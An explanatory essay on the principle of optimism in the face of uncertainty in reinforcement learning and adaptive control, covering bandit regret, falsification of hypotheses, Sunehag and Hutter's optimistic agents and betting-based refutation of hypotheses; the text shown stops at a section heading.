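# Optimism in the face of uncertainty: why an optimistic hypothesis is either rewarded or refuted

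## Learning about a world that answers only the actions taken

Optimism in the face of uncertainty is a rule for choosing actions in an environment that the agent does not yet understand. The agent keeps a set of hypotheses about how the environment behaves. For each one, it calculates the hypothesis's promise, which is how much reward it could collect if the hypothesis were true. It then acts in the way that would be best under the most promising hypothesis that its experience has not contradicted. Versions of the rule appear in statistics, control engineering and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with agents that learn by trial and error. The rule can look reckless, and the usual defence of it relies on the fact that the agent learns only what follows the actions it takes.

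### Actions, rewards and regret

In the general setting, the agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward (a number that measures how well the agent is doing), and the agent acts again. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, call the full record of these exchanges a history. A deterministic environment is a function that takes a history and an action and returns an observation and a reward. A stochastic environment gives probabilities for them instead. A policy is a function that gives the agent's next action for any history. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the loop with an agent that takes action 2 in state 65, receives 7 units of reward and lands in state 15. Some steps later it is back in state 65 and takes action 2 again,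 but this time it receives 5 units and lands in state 44.

In the simplest case, the bandit problem, the agent's actions don't change what its later actions will bring. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, explain that the name comes from an imagined slot machine with several arms. The ordinary one-armed machine is called a "bandit" because it reliably takes players' money. Each arm has its own unknown distribution of rewards, and on each round the player pulls one arm and collects its reward. Lai and Robbins considered clinical trials a worthier application, where the arms are treatments of unknown efficacy and the rounds are patients. Lattimore and Szepesvári, in *Bandit Algorithms*, call the number of rounds the horizon. The longer the horizon, the more reward the player loses by settling early on the wrong arm.

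To compare policies one needs a score, and the standard one is regret. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, defines it as the expected total reward obtainable by someone who knew the environment, minus the expected total reward the policy actually obtains. If $\mu^*$ is the expected reward of the best arm, $r_n$ the reward on round $n$ and $N$ the horizon, then

$$\text{Regret}(N) = N\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n=1}^{N} r_n\right].$$

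An agent has three rounds to choose between two arms, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0. The left arm gives 1 with probability 0.8 and the right arm with probability 0.5, but the agent doesn't know these probabilities. It follows a crude policy of pulling the right arm until it gets a 0, then pulling the left arm in every remaining round. Its expected reward in the first round is 0.5. In the second round it pulls the right arm again with probability 0.5, so its expected reward is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65. In the third round it pulls the right arm with probability 0.25, so its expected reward is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.725. The total is 1.875. An agent that knew the probabilities would pull the left arm all three times, for an expected total of 2.4, so the regret is 0.525.

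Lai and Robbins reach the same quantity by counting pulls of inferior arms. Each such pull adds the gap between that arm's mean and the best mean, here 0.3, to the regret. The agent expects to pull the right-hand arm 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 times, and 0.3 × 1.75 is again 0.525. Regret in a bandit is therefore a count of pulls of inferior arms, each weighted by that arm's gap. The agent cannot compute it without knowing $\mu^*$, so it serves as a score for whoever designs or analyses the policy. It is a stricter test than whether the agent eventually behaves well, because mistakes made while learning count in full.

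### What the agent never sees

A weather forecaster who gives rain a 70 per cent chance finds out the next day whether it rained, and would have found out just the same if he had said 10 per cent. His forecast doesn't affect what he observes, so even a bad forecaster sees the evidence against his forecasts.

A hypothesis about an environment that reacts to the agent specifies what would follow each available action after each possible history. One can picture it as a very large table. Each round uncovers a single entry, the one for the history that has occurred and the action the agent took. Kaelbling, in *Associative Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts reinforcement learning with supervised learning, where a teacher supplies the right answer for each case. The reward signal indicates how successful the chosen action was and carries no information about the others.

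Suppose there are two arms, that each arm always pays the same amount, and that the agent considers three hypotheses possible.

| Hypothesis | Left arm pays | Right arm pays |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The agent pulls the left arm and receives 0.5, which rules out C but fits both A and B. If the agent now adopts A, its best action is to pull left again, and it again receives 0.5, as A predicts. This can continue forever. If B is true, the agent loses 0.4 per round, or 40 units over a hundred rounds, without ever observing anything that counts against A. This is because A is wrong only about the right arm, and an agent that believes A has no reason to pull that arm.

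In the deterministic case the vocabulary for this is exact. An observation refutes a hypothesis if the hypothesis specifies a different observation or reward for the action the agent took. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the hypotheses the agent starts with, $h_{i-1}$ the history before step $i$, $a_i$ the action taken at that step, and $o_i$ and $r_i$ what came back. The surviving hypotheses after $t$ steps are

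$$\mathcal{M}_t = \{\nu \in \mathcal{M} : \nu(h_{i-1}, a_i) = (o_i, r_i) \text{ for every } i \le t\}.$$

Sunehag and Hutter build agents for finite classes of deterministic environments in this way, removing contradicted hypotheses and never adding any. The set can only shrink. One mismatch is enough to remove a hypothesis, and the removal is final. If the true environment is in $\mathcal{M}$ to begin with, it stays there, because it never disagrees with what happens. (Random rewards make matters less clean: there a hypothesis goes when the observations have become so improbable under it that a rule fixed in advance discards it. Some hypotheses even leave the probabilities partly open, giving each arm a whole set of distributions, a credal set.)

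A hypothesis may survive in $\mathcal{M}_t$ because it has passed many tests or because the agent has never taken an action that would test it, and membership in the set does not show which. Which hypotheses survive depends on the policy as much as on the environment.

In a bandit problem, an agent that wonders about an arm it didn't pull can pull it on the next round, and the arm will behave as it would have on this one. In a general environment, once the agent has acted, it can no longer try a different action after the same history. It can learn from later experience what that action would have done only if its hypotheses link that outcome to ones it can still observe, for instance because the environment sometimes returns to the same state.

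Control engineers ran into this problem with their usual method, certainty equivalence, which estimates the unknown features of a system from the data so far and then applies the control that would be best if the estimate were correct. *Achieving Optimality in Adaptive Control* (Campi, 1997) gives a small example of how this goes wrong. A state $x$, which one can think of as a deviation from a target, evolves as $x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t + \text{noise}$, where $u_t$ is the controller's push. The aim is to keep the long-run average of $\tfrac{25}{24}x^2 + u^2$ low. The controller knows only that $a$ lies between 0 and 1 and that $b = \tfrac{8}{5}a - \tfrac{3}{5}$.

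Say the current estimate is $a = 1$, $b = 1$. The best control for that system is $u = -\tfrac{5}{8}x$. Put this into the equation and the unknown cancels:

$$a x + \left(\tfrac{8}{5}a - \tfrac{3}{5}\right)\left(-\tfrac{5}{8}x\right) = a x - a x + \tfrac{3}{8}x = \tfrac{3}{8}x.$$

Every candidate value of $a$ now gives the same prediction for the next state, so the next observation cannot favour one candidate over another. The estimate therefore stays at 1, and the controller keeps applying the control that hides the error. If the true values are $a = 0$ and $b = -\tfrac{3}{5}$, the average cost per step is 5/3, which is 60 per cent more than the achievable 25/24. In Campi's set-up, the estimate gets stuck this way if the first noise term exceeds one standard deviation, which happens about 16 per cent of the time.

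The problem is general, and *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (Mete, Singh and colleagues, 2020) traces its theory to the 1970s. Petr Mandl showed in 1974 that certainty equivalence finds the truth if any two hypotheses make different predictions for every action in every state, because every action then tests them. This condition is severe. Even a two-armed bandit fails it, because hypotheses A and B above agree about the left arm. Vivek Borkar and Pravin Varaiya showed in 1979 that without this condition, the estimates settle on a hypothesis that matches the true system only under the actions that hypothesis recommends. Noise can cause the same problem. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that an agent that always takes the action with the best average so far may get a few unlucky rewards from the best action early on, drop it, and never collect the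 data that would correct its estimate.

### Early forms of optimism

Older methods forced the agent to explore. Herbert Robbins proposed a procedure for two arms that reserved a sparse set of rounds for each arm in advance and pulled the arm with the better average on all other rounds. Control engineers added small disturbances to the input or occasionally broke the control loop. *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Campi and Kumar, 1998) discusses this approach alongside a different one that goes back to *A new family of optimal adaptive controllers for Markov chains* (Kumar and Becker, 1982).

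Kumar and Becker noticed that the errors that persist under certainty equivalence go in one direction. Suppose the agent has settled on a hypothesis and follows the policy that is best under it. The hypothesis correctly predicts what this policy earns, and the best policy for the true system earns at least as much. The hypothesis can therefore underestimate the best achievable reward but cannot overestimate it, just as A predicts 0.5 when 0.9 is achievable. To counter this bias, Kumar and Becker added a bonus for hypotheses that predict more reward, while the agent still looks for the hypothesis that best fits the data. According to Mete and colleagues, the weight on the bonus must grow without limit, but more slowly than the number of observations.

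In statistics, the idea arose through confidence bounds. Lai and Robbins wanted a policy whose regret grows only as the logarithm of the number of rounds, so they computed an upper confidence bound for each arm, roughly the highest mean reward that the data still leave plausible. Their 1985 rule takes the arms in rotation and compares each with a leader, the arm with the highest estimated mean among those pulled often enough. It pulls the arm whose turn it is if that arm's upper bound reaches the leader's estimated mean, and otherwise pulls the leader. Later accounts tend to simplify this rule. Mete, Singh and Kumar, for instance, describe it in *The RBMLE method for Reinforcement Learning* as a policy that plays the arm with the highest bound. Lai went on to develop simpler rules from such bounds in *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*.

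In the interval estimation method, which Kaelbling developed in the early 1990s, the agent records each action's trials and successes, computes a confidence interval for its probability of success, and takes the action with the highest upper bound. With 95 per cent intervals, an action that has succeeded in 60 of 100 trials has an upper bound of about 0.69. An action that has succeeded in one of two trials has an upper bound of about 0.91, so the agent takes it despite its worse record. A bound can be high because the action is known to be good or because little is known about it, and the agent treats both cases alike. In 1996 Kaelbling and colleagues listed "optimism in the face of uncertainty" as a useful heuristic, but they classed it, along with interval estimation, among ad hoc techniques that lacked a formal justification.

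The version closest to the language of hypotheses and refutation again came from adaptive control. Campi's rule, "Bet On the Best", is to determine which systems the observations have not yet falsified, select the one with the lowest optimal cost, and apply the decision that is best for it. In terms of reward, the rule is to act on the unrefuted hypothesis with the highest achievable reward. Bittanti and Campi (2006), in *Adaptive Control of Linear Time Invariant Systems*, later presented it as the general principle behind the cost-biased estimators that descend from Kumar and Becker, and argued that it can succeed where more standard ways of adding the bias fail.

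## Why an optimistic hypothesis is either rewarded or refuted

Campi's argument for betting on the best is that applying the control that is best for the most promising unfalsified system will lead "either to falsifying it or to getting optimality". The same reasoning works for slot machines and for environments that depend on a long history, because it uses only the reward a hypothesis predicted and the reward the agent received. It rests on several assumptions, and most problems with optimism arise when one of them fails.

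### The argument and its premises

1. The true environment is among the agent's hypotheses at the start, and the agent never discards it.
2. The agent acts in the way that is best under the surviving hypothesis with the highest promise.
3. If the agent acts on a hypothesis and gets less than the promise, its observations contradict that hypothesis.
4. The agent can refute only finitely many hypotheses.
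5. Whatever the agent does while it is learning, the best reward obtainable afterwards is as high as before.

The true hypothesis is never ruled out, so it is always among those the agent compares. No policy can obtain more reward than the true hypothesis predicts, so the hypothesis with the highest prediction, which the agent picks, predicts at least as much as any policy could obtain. If the agent receives the predicted reward, it does as well as an agent that knew the truth, even if the hypothesis is false. If it receives less, its observations contradict the hypothesis, and it drops that hypothesis and picks another. This can happen only finitely many times, so from some round on the agent obtains the maximum reward available. The last premise ensures that this maximum has not fallen in the meantime.

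Take three arms, A, B and C, which always pay 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5. The agent starts with five hypotheses, one of them true.

| Hypothesis | A pays | B pays | C pays | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6, from B |
| h1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9, from A |
| h2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8, from B |
| h3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6, from B |
| h4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5, from C |

An optimist begins with h1, pulls A and receives 0.3, which refutes h1. Of the remaining hypotheses, h2 predicts the highest reward, 0.8 from B, so the agent pulls B. It receives 0.6, which refutes both h2 and h4. The true hypothesis and h3 remain, and both predict that B is the best arm, with a reward of 0.6, so the agent stays on B for good. Its total regret is 0.3, all from the first round, because the pull that refuted h2 was already a pull of the best arm. h3 is wrong about C, and the agent never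 discovers this because it never pulls C, but the error adds no regret because h3 is right about which arm to pull.

An agent that happens to start from h4 pulls C and receives 0.5, as h4 predicts, so it keeps pulling C forever and loses 0.1 a round. After three rounds it has lost as much as the optimist ever will. Its pulls of C refute h3, which is false but would have sent it to the best arm. They never refute h4, so the agent stays on C.

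### How the premises fail

Small changes to the example break the premises one at a time. Suppose C really pays 0.7, while all five hypotheses still put it at 0.5 or 0.1, so the truth is missing from the list. The optimist ends up on B as before and receives the 0.6 that the surviving hypotheses predict, so it has no way to notice that it is losing 0.1 a round. This is the normal situation in realistically complex environments, since nobody can write down a list that is sure to contain the exact truth. One remedy is to use weaker hypotheses, for instance that an arm pays at least a certain amount on average, which can be true of an environment that the agent cannot fully describe.

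An agent can easily find the highest promise in a table with five rows. With millions of hypotheses, or with hypotheses that are themselves complicated models, finding it can take more computation than the agent has. If the agent settles for a fairly high promise instead, it may choose one like h4's.

Next, suppose the arms pay 1 or 0 at random, and the numbers in the table are the probabilities of a 1. Even if h1 is true, arm A pays 0 one time in ten, so a single 0 does not refute h1. A rule that discards hypotheses once they become too improbable, such as the threshold that Sunehag and Hutter use for random environments, can discard the true hypothesis by accident. Some hypotheses can also never be refuted. If a hypothesis predicts that A will eventually pay a huge reward but doesn't say when, any number of disappointing rounds is consistent with it.

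Without the finiteness premise, the agent can receive less than it expects in every round. Suppose we replace h1 with an infinite list of hypotheses, one for each round $n$, under which A pays 0.3 before round $n$ and 1 from then on. In round 1, the agent pulls A on the hypothesis that the high payments start immediately. It receives 0.3, which refutes that hypothesis, and moves to the one under which they start in round 2. The same thing happens in every later round, so the agent always earns 0.3.

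Finally, suppose the first pull of A jams the machine, so that every arm gives 0 reward afterwards. The optimist's first action refutes h1, and its later behaviour is optimal only in the trivial sense that no other action would do better. Sunehag and Hutter make the same point about an agent that has the option of destroying itself.

Another objection is that optimism can be inefficient even when every premise holds. Suppose a fourth arm gives no reward but reveals the rewards of the other three. Pulling it is not the best choice under any hypothesis, so an optimistic agent never does, even when a long list of hypotheses means that pulling it would sacrifice the least reward while learning. The agent still ends up on the best arm, but it gives up more reward than necessary along the way.

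Campi's own theorem needs only two conditions. First, if the system the controller acts on predicted a lower long-run cost than actually occurs, that system must eventually be falsified. Second, the true system must belong to the unfalsified set from some time on, so noise can exclude it for a while as long as it later returns for good. Campi applies the first condition to whole sequences of chosen systems, so it also rules out an endless run of disappointments like the one above. Because he judges the controller by its average cost over an infinite future, a finite period of early mistakes doesn't affect the result.

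### Good news gets tested, bad news does not

The optimist in the example pulled A because h1 put it at 0.9, and B because h2 put it at 0.8. It never pulled C to check whether C was as poor as h3 predicted. Sunehag and Hutter describe this as a general feature of optimistic agents, which investigate whether a policy is as good as the hypotheses allow, but not whether something is bad. They contrast this with agents that explore for the sake of knowledge. Suppose one option returns between 0 and 0.3 and another between 0.7 and 0.8. An optimist takes the second option. An agent that tries whatever it is most uncertain about takes the first, even though the most it could get there is less than the least it could get from the second.

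The agent can safely leave pessimistic hypotheses untested as long as it hasn't ruled out the true hypothesis. If C were the best arm, the true hypothesis would predict a higher reward from C than B gives, and the agent would pull C.

Kumar and Becker's observation, that a hypothesis which survives its own use can promise too little but not too much, fits in one line of algebra. Write $V(\pi,\nu)$ for the reward that policy $\pi$ obtains in environment $\nu$, and $V^*(\nu)$ for the promise of $\nu$. Let $\mu$ be the true environment. Suppose an agent acts on $\nu$, using the policy $\pi$ that is best under it, and never observes anything that contradicts $\nu$. Then

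$$V^*(\nu) = V(\pi,\nu) = V(\pi,\mu) \le V^*(\mu).$$

Only the second equality requires survival, which means that $\nu$ correctly predicts everything that $\pi$ brings about. Hung, Hsieh and colleagues, in *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, present a chain of this form as the key to Kumar and Becker's method. The chain applies to any agent, optimistic or not. For the agent stuck on h4, it is 0.5 = 0.5 = 0.5 ≤ 0.6.

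Optimism gives the other inequality. An optimistic agent chose $\nu$ because $V^*(\nu) \ge V^*(\mu)$, so the two values must be equal. The agent therefore obtains the best reward possible in the true environment, and the derivation does not assume that $\nu$ is true. In *A dual process theory of optimistic cognition*, Sunehag and Hutter (2014) call this the key property of an optimistic hypothesis, that an agent that acts on it without meeting a contradiction is well rewarded "even if it is wrong".

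In this environment, h1 and h2 are self-refuting, in the sense that acting on them produces the evidence against them. A self-contradictory hypothesis, such as one under which A yields 0.9 and no arm yields more than 0.5, is false in every possible environment, so the agent can reject it without pulling any arm. By contrast, h1 would be true of some other machine, and the agent can learn that it is false of this one only by pulling A.

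h4 is self-confirming, a term from game theory. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, study situations in which each player responds as well as possible to his beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens in the course of play. No player ever sees his beliefs contradicted, although his beliefs about what would happen in situations that never arise may be false. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call such false beliefs "superstitions". They find them also at the root of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's warning that a pattern observed under one policy may not outlast a change of policy. A false belief about an untried policy can work in either direction. A government that wrongly expects the policy to succeed adopts it and is disappointed, as the optimist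 was with arm A. One that wrongly expects it to fail never adopts it and never learns better.

h4 remains false whatever the agent believes, because arm B yields 0.6 regardless, but the agent has no occasion to notice the error. People sometimes mistakenly call this kind of error self-fulfilling. A self-fulfilling belief makes itself true, as when depositors believe that a bank is about to fail and cause it to fail by withdrawing their money.

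### An algorithm with a proof

Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, turned the argument into an algorithm for any finite class of deterministic environments. They do not assume that situations recur or that the agent can recover from mistakes. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts them geometrically, multiplying a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$ for a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. The value $V^\pi_\nu(h)$ is the discounted sum of the rewards that policy $\pi$ collects in environment $\nu$ after history $h$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step has value 10, and pulling arm B forever has value 6.

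The agent proceeds as follows.

1. Among all surviving environments $\nu$ and all policies $\pi$, it chooses the pair $(\pi^*, \nu^*)$ with the highest value given the history so far. If there is a tie, it takes the environment that comes first in a fixed list.
2. It takes the action that $\pi^*$ prescribes and notes the observation and reward.
3. It deletes every environment that predicted something else.
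4. If $\nu^*$ has survived, it returns to step 2. Otherwise it returns to step 1.

The agent does not compare promises again while its current hypothesis stands. One might worry that some rival has overtaken that hypothesis in the meantime, and the main lemma in the proof rules this out. Suppose that at a later time $s$ a surviving rival $\tilde\nu$, with policy $\tilde\pi$, promised more than $\nu^*$ does. Both environments have survived everything since the agent chose $\nu^*$ at time $t$, so both predicted the same rewards for that stretch. Call their discounted sum $C$. Then at time $t$ the agent could have considered following $\pi^*$ until $s$ and $\tilde\pi$ afterwards, and in $\tilde\nu$ that plan was worth

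$$C + \gamma^{s-t}\,V^{\tilde\pi}_{\tilde\nu}(h_s) \;>\; C + \gamma^{s-t}\,V^{\pi^*}_{\nu^*}(h_s) \;=\; V^{\pi^*}_{\nu^*}(h_t).$$

So the value under $\tilde\nu$ was already higher at time $t$, and the agent would have chosen $\tilde\nu$ then. This argument relies on geometric discounting, which keeps the relative weights of any two future rewards the same as time passes. An agent that counted only the next ten rounds would ignore a large reward due in round 15 until round 6, so a rival hypothesis could become the most optimistic without any contradiction.

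The main result, Theorem 27 in the longer paper of 2015, is that if the true environment $\mu$ is in the class, there is a time $T$ after which the agent acts optimally at every step. Each deletion is final and the class is finite, so after some time $T$ the agent deletes nothing more. From then on it keeps one hypothesis $\nu^*$ and follows $\pi^*$. Writing $\pi^\circ$ for the agent's own policy and $\mathcal{M}_t$ for the surviving environments,

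$$V^{\pi^\circ}_\mu(h_t) = V^{\pi^*}_{\nu^*}(h_t) = \max_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_t}\max_\pi V^\pi_\nu(h_t) \ge \max_\pi V^\pi_\mu(h_t).$$

The first step holds because $\nu^*$ never again mispredicts what the agent receives. The second follows from the lemma, and the third holds because $\mu$ is still in $\mathcal{M}_t$. The agent cannot do better in $\mu$ than the best policy, so the inequality is an equality. Sunehag and Hutter extend the result to agents that reconsider at every step and may switch between hypotheses tied for the highest promise.

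The theorem has two limitations. First, it compares the agent with the best policy available after the history $h_t$, which may be a poor one if the agent's earlier actions have ruled out better outcomes. Hutter's heaven-and-hell example, where one of two actions leads to the lowest reward forever and nothing indicates which, shows that no agent can avoid this in general. Second, the theorem puts no bound on $T$. A false hypothesis can agree with the truth for a million steps and differ on the next one, so the agent never knows whether more refutations will follow.

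The error bound, Theorem 29, counts bad steps without regard to when they occur. The agent's value falls short of the best possible by more than $\varepsilon$ on at most

$$K\cdot\frac{-\ln(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))}{1-\gamma}$$

steps, where $K$ is the number of contradictions. $K$ is at most one less than the number of environments, because the agent never contradicts the truth. For five environments, a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, this gives $4 \times 4.605 / 0.1$, or about 184 steps. The version of 2012 multiplied by the full number of environments and would have allowed 230.

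The bound holds because distant rewards hardly count. At a discount factor of 0.9, all rewards more than 44 steps ahead add less than 0.1 to the total. If the current hypothesis correctly predicts the next 44 steps, the agent receives the predicted rewards over those steps, and any later errors reduce its return by less than the tolerance. A larger shortfall is therefore possible only in the 44 steps before a contradiction. Four such windows make 176 steps, and the theorem's simpler formula gives a slightly looser bound of 184.

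The three-arm example also has five hypotheses, so the bound applies to it, but very loosely. Before the first pull, the optimist's future rewards are worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.7, compared with an optimum of 6. From the second pull on, they are worth the full 6. The optimist therefore makes one bad step, while the bound is 184. Much of this gap arises because the theorem also has to cover environments where an action has consequences dozens of steps later. The bound also grows in proportion to the number of environments. Sunehag and Hutter mitigate this by counting "laws", rules that each predict part of an observation, instead of environments.

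### An expected-value maximiser that stays at home

The natural alternative to optimism is a Bayesian agent, which gives each hypothesis a prior probability, updates these probabilities as evidence comes in, and follows the policy with the highest expected value. Sunehag and Hutter remark that such an agent can fail to become optimal even when there are finitely many hypotheses, all deterministic and all with positive prior probability, and their later paper gives an example.

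Six states lie in a line, and the agent starts at the left end and can step left or right. The reward is 0 at the left end and −1 each time the agent is in one of the four middle states. At the right end, it is +1 in environment $\nu_1$ and −1 in environment $\nu_2$. If $\nu_1$ is true and the agent is patient enough, it should cross the line and stay at the right end. If $\nu_2$ is true, it should never leave the left end. Sunehag and Hutter observe that an agent with a simplicity-based prior, which gives it no reason to favour $\nu_1$, will not explore the line if its discount factor is "only modestly high". (Their paper at one point swaps the labels and has crossing as optimal in $\nu_2$.)

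With a discount factor of 0.9, crossing is worth about 3.1 if $\nu_1$ is true. If $\nu_2$ is true, the agent discovers this at the far end and walks back, having collected −1 nine times, which comes to about −6.1 after discounting. With equal priors, the expected value of crossing is therefore about −1.5, while staying at home is worth 0, so the Bayesian agent stays. It receives 0 at every step, as it would in either environment, so its probabilities never change, and if $\nu_1$ is true it never gets the 3.1 available from crossing.

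The optimistic agent compares a predicted value of 3.1 with one of 0 and sets out. It either finds the reward or refutes $\nu_1$ and returns home with a loss of 6.1.

Sunehag and Hutter give the Bayesian agent a third hypothesis, under which the right end gives a very large reward. If that reward is 10 and all three hypotheses are equally likely, crossing has an expected value of almost 20, so the agent crosses. It then discovers whether $\nu_1$ or $\nu_2$ is true, even though the hypothesis that led it to cross is false. Optimism again drives the exploration, but here it comes from the prior. Sunehag and Hutter prove more generally that a Bayesian agent becomes nearly optimal if its prior gives the truth enough weight and the value it expects under its averaged forecast is eventually never less than the value achievable in the true environment.

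### Whether optimism is rational

An optimist does not maximise expected value under any single set of beliefs, which makes it irrational on the classical view. Sunehag and Hutter reply with weaker axioms for an agent that accepts or rejects bets. The strict axioms include a symmetry condition, under which an agent that accepts a bet must be willing to reject the other side of it. They also require that sums of acceptable bets be acceptable and that the agent take any sure profit. Together, these conditions force the agent to behave as if it had one probability distribution and accepted the bets with positive expected value.

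Under the weaker axioms, an agent that rejects a bet must accept the other side, but it may also accept both sides. It must reject sure losses and any combination of bets that it rejects individually. Such an agent behaves as if it had a set of distributions and accepted a bet whenever at least one of them gives the bet a positive expected value. When choosing between options, it takes the one with the highest best-case expected value across the set, which is the optimistic rule.

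The standard objection to accepting both sides of a bet is that a bookmaker can exploit an agent that does so. Suppose the agent's set of hypotheses includes a 40 per cent and a 60 per cent chance of heads, and it is offered a bet that wins 1 on heads and loses 1.1 on tails. At 60 per cent the bet has an expected value of 0.16, so the agent accepts. It also accepts the reverse bet on tails, which has the same expected value at 40 per cent. If it holds both bets on one toss, it loses 0.1 however the coin lands. Sunehag and Hutter answer that an agent acting in sequence takes one bet at a time, so the bookmaker won't necessarily get the chance to combine them. They add that in many situations the agent sees an outcome only if it accepts the bet, and what it learns early can raise its later earnings.

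A Bayesian can accept this last point and still object that an agent planning its whole future under its prior already takes into account what it might learn. Sunehag and Hutter discuss a choice between an option known to return between 0.7 and 0.8 and one known to return between 0.2 and 0.85. The optimist chooses the second because its best case is higher. With a uniform belief over each range, the second option's expected return is only 0.525, against 0.75 for the first, so it is worse in a single choice. But suppose the choice recurs, the uncertain option returns the same amount every time, and, for simplicity, the other option returns exactly 0.75. Trying the uncertain option once loses 0.225 in expectation, but gains about 0.008 in each later round, because the agent will keep it in the unlikely event that it proves better. A Bayesian who expects more than about thirty rounds will therefore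 try it too, while the optimist tries it even if there are only two.

The objection is stronger in the line world, where crossing loses 1.5 on average at even odds and the optimist crosses anyway. It would cross even if $\nu_1$ had one chance in a million, because it considers how much reward is possible under a hypothesis and ignores how probable the hypothesis is. In return, it gets a guarantee that holds whichever environment in the class is the true one, while the Bayesian agent gets the best average according to its prior.

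Sunehag and Hutter prefer the guarantee because priors are largely arbitrary and real agents cannot carry out the Bayesian calculation. With a discount factor of 0.99999, rewards matter for roughly 100,000 steps, and no practical planner can simulate that far ahead for every decision. A Bayesian agent that plans over a shorter horizon undervalues what it could learn and is likely to stay with a policy much worse than the best. They cite an approximate Bayesian agent whose designers had to add random exploratory moves for this reason. The argument is strong for agents that must approximate, but weak in the line world, where the full calculation takes a few lines. Sunehag and Hutter themselves say the strict axioms suit an agent that can plan its entire life, and such an agent should stay at home if it thinks the odds are even.

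## Refuting a promise when rewards are noisy

Suppose the arms in the five-hypothesis example now pay 1 or 0 at random. Under h1, arm A has a 0.9 chance of paying 1, but the true chance is 0.3. A single 0 from A no longer refutes h1, and even ten zeros in a row are possible under h1, with a probability of one in ten billion. No record of rewards can contradict a hypothesis that gives every outcome a nonzero probability, so for such a hypothesis the argument's third premise, that a broken promise contradicts the hypothesis, is never strictly true.

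An improbable record is not enough to refute a hypothesis. If an arm gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, every particular record of 100 pulls has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, and one of those records has to occur. A rule that discarded hypotheses only because they made the record improbable would soon discard the true one.

### Cournot's principle

The usual solution is to choose the improbable event before seeing the rewards. Before pulling A ten times, the agent picks the event "at least four zeros". Its probability is about 0.013 under h1 and about 0.99 under the truth. If the event happens, the agent drops h1.

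Statisticians call the rule behind this Cournot's principle, which is that an event singled out in advance and with a very small probability will not happen. According to *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018), the nineteenth-century French scholar Antoine Augustin Cournot seems to have been the first to say explicitly that probability theory gains empirical meaning only by ruling out such events. The mathematician Émile Borel called the principle "the only law of chance", according to Shafer's *A Betting Interpretation for Probabilities and Dempster-Shafer Degrees of Belief* (2010). The principle gives no direct meaning to a single probability of 40 per cent, but it does give meaning to a theory under which many independent events each have that probability, because such a theory makes some statements about the whole series almost certain.

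The test above is a problem for a learning agent because it fixes ten pulls of A in advance, whereas an optimistic agent pulls A only as long as A looks best. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (Shafer, 2023) describes a notorious case in which data collection depended on the data. Joseph Rhine's laboratory, which studied extra-sensory perception, tested each subject until the success rate looked statistically significant, then stopped and combined the results. Someone who runs an ordinary fixed-sample test after every observation, and can stop after any of them, will eventually reject a true hypothesis.

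### Betting against a hypothesis

Shafer's alternative goes back to the twentieth-century French mathematician Jean Ville. A bettor starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each outcome at the odds the hypothesis implies, never staking more than he has. If the hypothesis is true, these bets are fair and he is unlikely to multiply his money by much. If he does get rich, that counts against the hypothesis, and the size of his fortune measures how strongly. Shafer and his collaborator Vladimir Vovk have used this principle under several names, including "the game-theoretic version of Cournot's principle".

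Cournot's principle is a special case. An event with probability $\alpha$ corresponds to a bet that pays $1/\alpha$ if the event happens and nothing otherwise. But the bettor can also bet a little at a time and change his bets as he goes.

At h1's odds, a stake on 0 returns ten times its amount and a stake on 1 returns 1/0.9 times its amount. If the bettor thinks that A pays 1 with probability 0.3, he puts 70 per cent of his capital on 0 and 30 per cent on 1 before each pull. A 0 then multiplies his capital by 7 and a 1 divides it by 3. If h1 is true, the expected multiplier is 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 1, so he gains nothing on average. If A pays 0, 1, 0, 0, his capital goes from 1 to 7, then 2.3, 16.3 and 114.

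That final figure is also the likelihood ratio, the probability of the record under the bettor's own hypothesis divided by its probability under h1. This ratio arises whenever a bettor divides his money according to a rival hypothesis. Shafer's earlier essay shows the converse, that any betting strategy of this kind amounts to naming a rival hypothesis.

The more wrong the hypothesis is, the faster the bettor's capital grows. If A gives a reward with probability 0.3, the logarithm of his capital grows by 1.03 per pull on average, and his capital passes 100 after about five pulls. The error in h2 is smaller, since it puts B at 0.8 when the truth is 0.6. A bettor who knows the truth gains only 0.105 per pull against h2 and needs 45 to 50 pulls to reach 100. A slightly inflated promise therefore takes longer to refute than a wild one, but the agent loses less reward per pull in the meantime.

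Shafer attaches some conditions. The bettor may not borrow to continue after a loss. If he tries several strategies, each with its own money, he must report their combined result, not only the winner's. He can't claim the 114 if he kept betting and lost it. A rule that discards a hypothesis as soon as the capital reaches a fixed level satisfies this last condition, because the bettor then stops betting.

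### Why the agent can choose its own evidence

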